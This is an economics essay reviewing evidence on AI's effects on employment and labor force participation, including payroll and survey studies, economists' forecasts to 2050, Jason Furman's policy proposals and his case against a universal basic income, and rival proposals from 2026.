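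Some people who leave the labor force never return, and they have a large effect on the participation rate. A man who leaves at 40 and stays out lowers prime-age participation for fifteen years. If 0.6 percent of prime-age men did this each year, their participation rate would eventually fall by nine points, as much as it fell between the 1950s and 2016. A yearly loss that small would be easy to overlook in monthly jobs figures.

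Economists interviewed for *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, made a similar point about AI. The article reports that the pain of the transition will depend on how quickly change comes and how many sectors it affects. If change is slow, older workers can finish their careers and younger ones can train for something else. If it affects only some sectors, displaced workers can move to the others. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab expects adoption to take time, and noted that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have gone digital. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia was more worried, saying that the safety net was built for temporary shocks and that this one might be permanent. If it is, workers could be out of work indefinitely, and Furman's reassurance about the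 long run fails.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) present the most detailed evidence that AI is already reducing employment. They used records from ADP, a large payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, mainly using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and tracked employment by age.

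Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. If each set of groups had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed set would have ended with 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 in the other. That gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent.

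Employers mostly achieved this by hiring fewer young people, not by letting more of them go. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and less exposed jobs. This is close to the case in which wages cannot fall and all of the adjustment comes through employment, although base pay leaves out bonuses and stock, which are large in many exposed jobs. Furman's account is about workers who lose jobs to technology and must find new ones, but the people affected here are young people who were not hired in the first place.

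One result points to AI more directly than the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people use the AI model Claude to sort occupations by whether it mostly does the task or mostly helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group and held up in the second.

The economists present their findings as early signs, not proof, that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later fall only reversed that boom. The economists estimate that employment in the most exposed jobs fell about 30 points relative to the least exposed after mid-2020. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 went beyond it. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees cuts the estimated effect roughly in half. That could be because something else, such as disrupted schooling, hurt educated young workers,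 or because AI is best at what people learn in school.

The payroll sample is also unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. The 19 percent gap may therefore describe white-collar work at large firms better than the country as a whole.

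### Little sign of wider unemployment

If employers hire fewer young graduates, more of those graduates should be out of work unless they find something else. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to look for this among people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer in school. They compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year.

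Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. They then added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching. This raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The second test matters for Furman's argument because it includes some of the people who leave the labor force and are no longer counted in the unemployment rate.

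Both studies can be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job may work in a shop or a hospital instead, which widens the payroll gap without adding to unemployment. The survey samples few recent graduates, so it could also miss a modest effect. If AI had been reducing hiring gradually since 2022, the earlier summers would already reflect part of the damage, and 2026 would not stand out much against them.

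Among workers of all ages, there is even less sign of disruption. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compared occupations by their exposure to AI. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were already displacing workers on a large scale, the most exposed group should have done worse. In Census Bureau data, only 5 percent of firms reported any effect of AI on their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

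SIEPR nonetheless accepts that AI may explain part of the weak market for new graduates, whose unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. This is hard to settle because hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to slow after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out. AI could do little office work then, so it is a more plausible cause of the declines since 2024 than of the initial slowdown.

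None of this yet amounts to the fall in participation that Furman fears. AI seems to have made one route into the labor market harder, but most of the people affected have apparently found another. Whether they keep doing so depends on how many occupations reduce hiring at the same time.

### What economists expect by 2050

In a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, James Stock of Harvard thought a decline in participation more likely, as workers whom AI makes obsolete drop out. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for numerical forecasts of the economy, first without assuming a pace of AI progress, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid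 scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their median forecasts for labor force participation in 2050 were 59.2 percent with slow progress, 57.0 percent with moderate progress and 55.0 percent with rapid progress, as HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reported from the paper's tables. The rate was about 62 percent when they answered. An aging population explains much of the expected decline, but Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

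Even if AI became better than people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect it to reduce labor force participation about as fast as the forces Furman describes reduced it among prime-age men between 1955 and 2016. In the forecast, AI accounts for half of a seven-point fall over about 25 years, which is 3.5 points, or 0.14 points a year. The two rates cover different populations, since the forecast includes everyone aged 16 and over.

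In the rapid scenario, the middle 80 percent of the economists' forecasts for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5 to 61.0 percent. The economists disagreed more about the effects of capable AI on the economy than about how capable AI would become. To reach 45.5 percent, participation would have to fall about 0.7 percentage points a year for a quarter of a century. That is twice the pace at which prime-age men left the labor force between 1989 and 1995.

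## Furman's policy advice and his case against a universal basic income

Furman believes that institutions largely determine how much technology hurts workers, so most of his advice is about taxes, schools and wages, and little is about AI itself. He gives most of his measures only a phrase each. The details are in the 2016 White House report he signed.

| What the chapter recommends | Problem it addresses | Example from the 2016 report |
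|---|---|---|
| Basic research, and rules on competition, privacy and cybersecurity | Too little innovation | More federal money for AI research |
| Education and training | Workers lack the skills for new jobs | Two free years of community college |
| Better job matching | Displaced workers miss openings that exist | Job-search help and counseling |
| Adequate demand | Too few openings | Up to 52 extra weeks of unemployment benefits in states losing jobs quickly |
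| Taxes that encourage work | Falling participation | A stronger Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings |
| A more progressive tax system | Gains going mostly to the top | A 28 percent top rate on capital gains |
| Higher minimum wages and stronger bargaining | Falling relative pay | Stronger protections for union organizing |

The report's most ambitious proposal concerned training. The main federal program trained only about 175,000 people a year. Raising its budget from $3 billion to $18 billion would have matched Germany's spending as a share of GDP. At $6,000 per person, the extra $15 billion would have paid to retrain 2.5 million more people a year.

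The report also proposed wage insurance, which the chapter leaves out. Experienced workers who lost their jobs earned at least 10 percent less in their next job, on average, and those with more than 20 years in the old job earned nearly a quarter less. Wage insurance would replace up to half the difference.

Almost nothing on the list is specific to AI, and Furman sees that as a strength. He writes that the country would have a lot to do "with or without AI" to reduce inequality and raise participation. The case for policies that are worth having anyway doesn't depend on a forecast. But the chapter gives no costs or order of priority, so it offers little help to a government that can afford only two or three of these measures.

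The White House report also made an exception that the chapter omits. It said the government would probably need a more aggressive response, possibly including job creation, if AI displaced far more workers than earlier technology had. The report's cover letter said machines were unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years, a prediction that looks much less reliable ten years later.

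### The case against replacing the safety net

Charles Murray proposed a universal basic income from the right and Andy Stern from the left, and the idea was popular among technologists. Furman argues against versions that would replace some or all of the existing safety net, which includes food assistance, cash aid for poor families and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

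Furman's first premise is that automation will not make most people unemployable. Some workers will lack the skills for the well-paid jobs it creates, and others will fail to find those jobs. Training and assistance with job searches address these problems directly, while a monthly check does not. In the 2016 speech that the White House report reprinted, Furman added that policy should not be "premised on giving up" on keeping workers employed. He dropped that line from the chapter, so the argument there depends more on which policies work and less on the value of employment.

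Training does little for people who keep their jobs but earn less. Furman accepts that technology could increase inequality and even poverty, so he wants redistribution as well as training. The second premise of his case against a universal basic income is that American taxes and transfers already favor the lower half of the income distribution, so spreading the same money over everyone would leave less for the poorest.

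Suppose there are ten households, four of them poor, and a budget of 100. A targeted program can give the four poor households 25 each. A UBI gives all ten households 10 each, so each poor household gets 15 less. To keep the poor at 25, the government would have to pay everyone 25, which would cost 250.

Supporters of a UBI have a good reply. Suppose the government pays everyone 25 and raises the missing 150 by taxing the six better-off households an extra 25 each. Those six get 25 and pay it back, and the poor households keep their 25, so everyone ends up with the same income as under the targeted program, even though recorded taxes and spending are two and a half times as large. The incentives to work can also be the same, because a benefit that shrinks as people earn more acts like a tax.

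Furman partly concedes this. He says a universal payment could meet the needs of the poorest if the country were willing to collect a much larger share of the economy in taxes. Paying $1,000 a month to about 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or 12 percent of GDP, while all federal revenue is around 17 percent. He also points out that the government would still have to choose whom to spend the new money on. If it can raise 250, it could give the four poor households 62.5 each.

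The example favors targeting because it assumes the money reaches everyone who needs it. According to the White House report, fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received unemployment benefits in 2016. A poor household that never applies, or can't get through the paperwork, would be better off with 10 from a UBI.

Targeting also matters less when more people need help. If seven of the ten households were poor, a targeted program could pay them about 14 each, compared with 10 under a UBI. If all ten were poor, both programs would pay 10 each. Furman's distributional argument therefore depends on his first premise, that AI will leave most people able to earn a living.

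His last premise is that existing programs work better than their critics say. He cites research finding that they discourage work much less, and reduce poverty much more, than had been claimed. Food assistance, Medicaid and the Earned Income Tax Credit also improved the later health, education and earnings of children whose families received them. These are good reasons to keep the programs, but they aren't reasons against adding cash payments to them.

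### Goolsbee's objections and a large cash trial

Austan Goolsbee, who chaired the CEA from 2010 to 2011, reached a similar conclusion in *Public Policy in an AI Economy*, a chapter in the same volume. He agreed that a UBI with a fixed budget would take money from the very poor. He also expected many low-wage workers to stop working if they had a basic income, though he acknowledged that separating income from work could be an advantage if AI had already caused high unemployment. And he doubted that the old programs would stay abolished, because some parents would spend the money badly, their children would go hungry, and a rich country would step in to help them.

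Goolsbee put more weight than Furman on the speed of job losses. If about 3.5 million driving jobs disappeared over 15 years, about 19,000 would go each month, compared with the some 5 million people who leave or lose a job every month. Losing the same number in two or three years would be much harder for the economy to absorb.

Furman cites a 2016 blog post by the startup investor Y Combinator about its plans to study basic income. The project became OpenResearch, a nonprofit that ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month.

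Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published the employment results in July 2024. Recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. Since they received $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, their other income was lower by about 13 cents for each extra dollar. Goolsbee was right about the direction of the effect, but it was modest.

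The trial also supports Furman on job quality. Recipients could afford to search longer for a good job, but the researchers found no improvement in the jobs they held. Follow-up papers reported that recipients' stress and mental health improved in the first year but the gains then faded, and that their net worth did not rise.

None of this shows what would happen if a basic income replaced the safety net. The payments came on top of existing benefits, nobody paid higher taxes to fund them, and recipients knew they would stop after three years. A permanent income might lead more people to quit their jobs, or to train for a new career.

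### How well training and wage insurance work

Furman's advice also depends on whether his alternatives work. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner review the evidence on both in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). On training, they cite Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022), who found that government programs had a mixed record and rarely produced large, lasting gains in earnings. Programs that prepare people for industries where local employers are hiring did much better. But these programs screen applicants, so a sixfold expansion would probably have to admit people they now turn away.

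Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost jobs because of imports. Its training and other support raised participants' earnings over the next ten years, but the yearly gain had faded by the end. Hyman suggested that it faded because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If he is right, a worker living through Furman's "series of short runs" might need to retrain more than once.

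The same program offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a new job at $40,000 could get half the difference, or $5,000 a year, for up to two years. Workers got the money only after starting a new job, so it rewarded going back to work. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. An earlier study found little difference in long-run earnings, which eases the concern that people would settle for bad jobs.

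Congress has let the program lapse, so people who lost jobs after June 30, 2022, cannot get the benefits. Reviving it for AI would be difficult because officials would have to decide whether AI or something else had caused a job loss. The program also would not help young people whom employers have stopped hiring in occupations exposed to AI, since they have no earlier wage to insure.

### Furman's views in 2024

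In his July 2024 essay on the future of work, Furman argued that governments should take technology mostly as given and called the idea of steering AI toward helping workers "entirely unrealistic." Economists can't reliably predict whether an invention will replace workers or make them more valuable, and sometimes they still disagree afterwards. Many companies would also profit from replacing people, and a government could hardly dissuade them all. He thought trying to redirect innovation would more likely produce less technology than better technology.

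He also rejected doing nothing. Americans had moved from farms to factories and then to services with a lot of help from government, which built high schools for the first transition and expanded colleges for the second. The United States already has one of the most flexible labor markets in the OECD, with weak unions and a low minimum wage relative to typical pay, but its prime-age employment rate is near the bottom. Furman concluded that a lack of support for workers is a bigger problem than a lack of flexibility for employers. The country spends 0.1 percent of GDP on active labor market policy, which prepares people for jobs and connects them to employers. Denmark spends about twenty times that share.

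But Furman was less confident about employment policy in the essay than in the chapter. He admitted that nobody knows enough about creating good jobs and connecting people to them to rely on that alone. Taxes and transfers are better understood, because "a dollar is a dollar" and the government knows who gets it. He wanted the country to use higher taxes at the top and broader benefits for everyone else to prepare for automation whose gains go to a small group of workers or to the owners of capital.

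The chapter had already recommended more progressive taxes, but redistribution now mattered more, partly as insurance in case training and job matching failed. This weakens his first argument against a UBI, which relied on those policies being the better answer. It doesn't affect his argument about targeting.

### Signing "We Must Act Now"

Two years later, Furman signed a statement calling for incentives, guardrails and institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society," an approach his essay had dismissed. The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Agrawal also co-edited the volume that contains Furman's chapter.

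More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed at first, and the number was nearing 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The economist John Cochrane mocked the idea of policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing" and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied that steering must come first because companies pursuing artificial general intelligence are in effect trying to displace people from meaningful work.

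Some critics raised objections similar to those Furman made in 2024. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, by a business partner of Brynjolfsson, welcomes the letter's call to understand AI's economic effects but rejects its call to steer AI. The economist David Henderson complained that the signers never said how policymakers would steer it.

Furman does not seem to have explained publicly why he signed. Axios reports that the organizers won broad agreement by keeping the text short and vague, so he may have supported its general message without accepting every word. He could also read "incentives" to mean taxes. The tax code favors spending on machines over hiring people, and changing that would influence what companies build without requiring officials to judge algorithms. He was not always so opposed to the idea. In an undated statement on joining the board of the Partnership on AI,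 a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, he said he wanted to "nurture the path of AI" so that it works for people, according to Partnership on AI's *Jason Furman*.

Or he may have changed his mind, as he has on a related subject, the market power of AI companies. His New York Times article on them is titled *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn't have been more wrong*. According to the Bretton Woods Committee's summary, he argues that the companies compete fiercely, contrary to fears of monopoly, but may still need regulation.

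The statement is hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay. It conflicts less with the chapter, which never discusses steering, though Furman did see "little basis" there for thinking that AI should dramatically change the direction of policy. Someone who believes that AI could outdo the Industrial Revolution within ten years has a basis for at least planning such a change. The White House report's exception allows for this, since it recommended stronger policies than it did for ordinary disruption if job losses went far beyond anything in the past.

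### Rival proposals in 2026

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, started the Economic Dignity Lab at Georgetown University to develop responses to AI's effects on jobs, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that full employment should be the main goal. He opposes both UBI and newer plans to give every American an equal "AI dividend" or a share in AI companies. He thinks these plans give too little weight to the purpose and social contact people get from work, and to how a shortage of workers raises pay. He also expects them to use up money that could create jobs, especially in care.

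Sperling revives the argument about work that Furman dropped from the chapter, and he goes further than Furman because he wants the country to create jobs directly. His model is the New Deal. President Roosevelt's aides told him that sending checks to the unemployed could cost much less than work programs, but he chose the programs. Job creation therefore has the same revenue problem as a UBI, although it needs to reach far fewer people.

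Public opinion leans slightly toward Sperling's position. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey in which 12,000 Americans imagined a future where AI and robots do almost all paid work. Asked how to provide incomes, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 percent chose a universal payment.

Matt Bruenig, who writes on the welfare state, is closer to Furman on whether AI requires a new paradigm. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that the solutions to economic insecurity already exist and that productive technology makes them easier to carry out. Most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired or caring for someone, and the country already supports many of them through public programs.

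For Dynan and colleagues, the choice depends on what AI does. They describe four possible futures over the next 30 years, without saying how likely each is, and compare them with official budget projections.

| Scenario | Added productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Policies that become relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | Keeping benefits and services in line with GDP |
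| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | More progressive taxes and transfers |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth | Unemployment benefits, wage insurance, training |
| Permanent displacement | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the top fifth | Public jobs, UBI, higher taxes on capital, public ownership of businesses |

Furman's chapter fits the second and third scenarios, and most of the policies he lists appear under them. A UBI appears only in the fourth, where his premise that displaced workers can find new jobs no longer holds for millions of people. His 2024 essay already considers one part of that scenario, the possibility that the gains will go to owners of capital.

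The fourth scenario also shows why his point about revenue matters. Productivity growth gets twice as large a boost as in the second scenario, but after 30 years federal debt is lower by 49 percent of GDP in both, because Dynan and her colleagues assume a tax rate of about 15 percent on the extra capital income, compared with about 26 percent on the top fifth's income in general. If the extra income in the fourth scenario were split between labor and capital, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP. Current tax law would therefore collect relatively little of the new income to pay for a UBI in the scenario where a UBI makes most sense.
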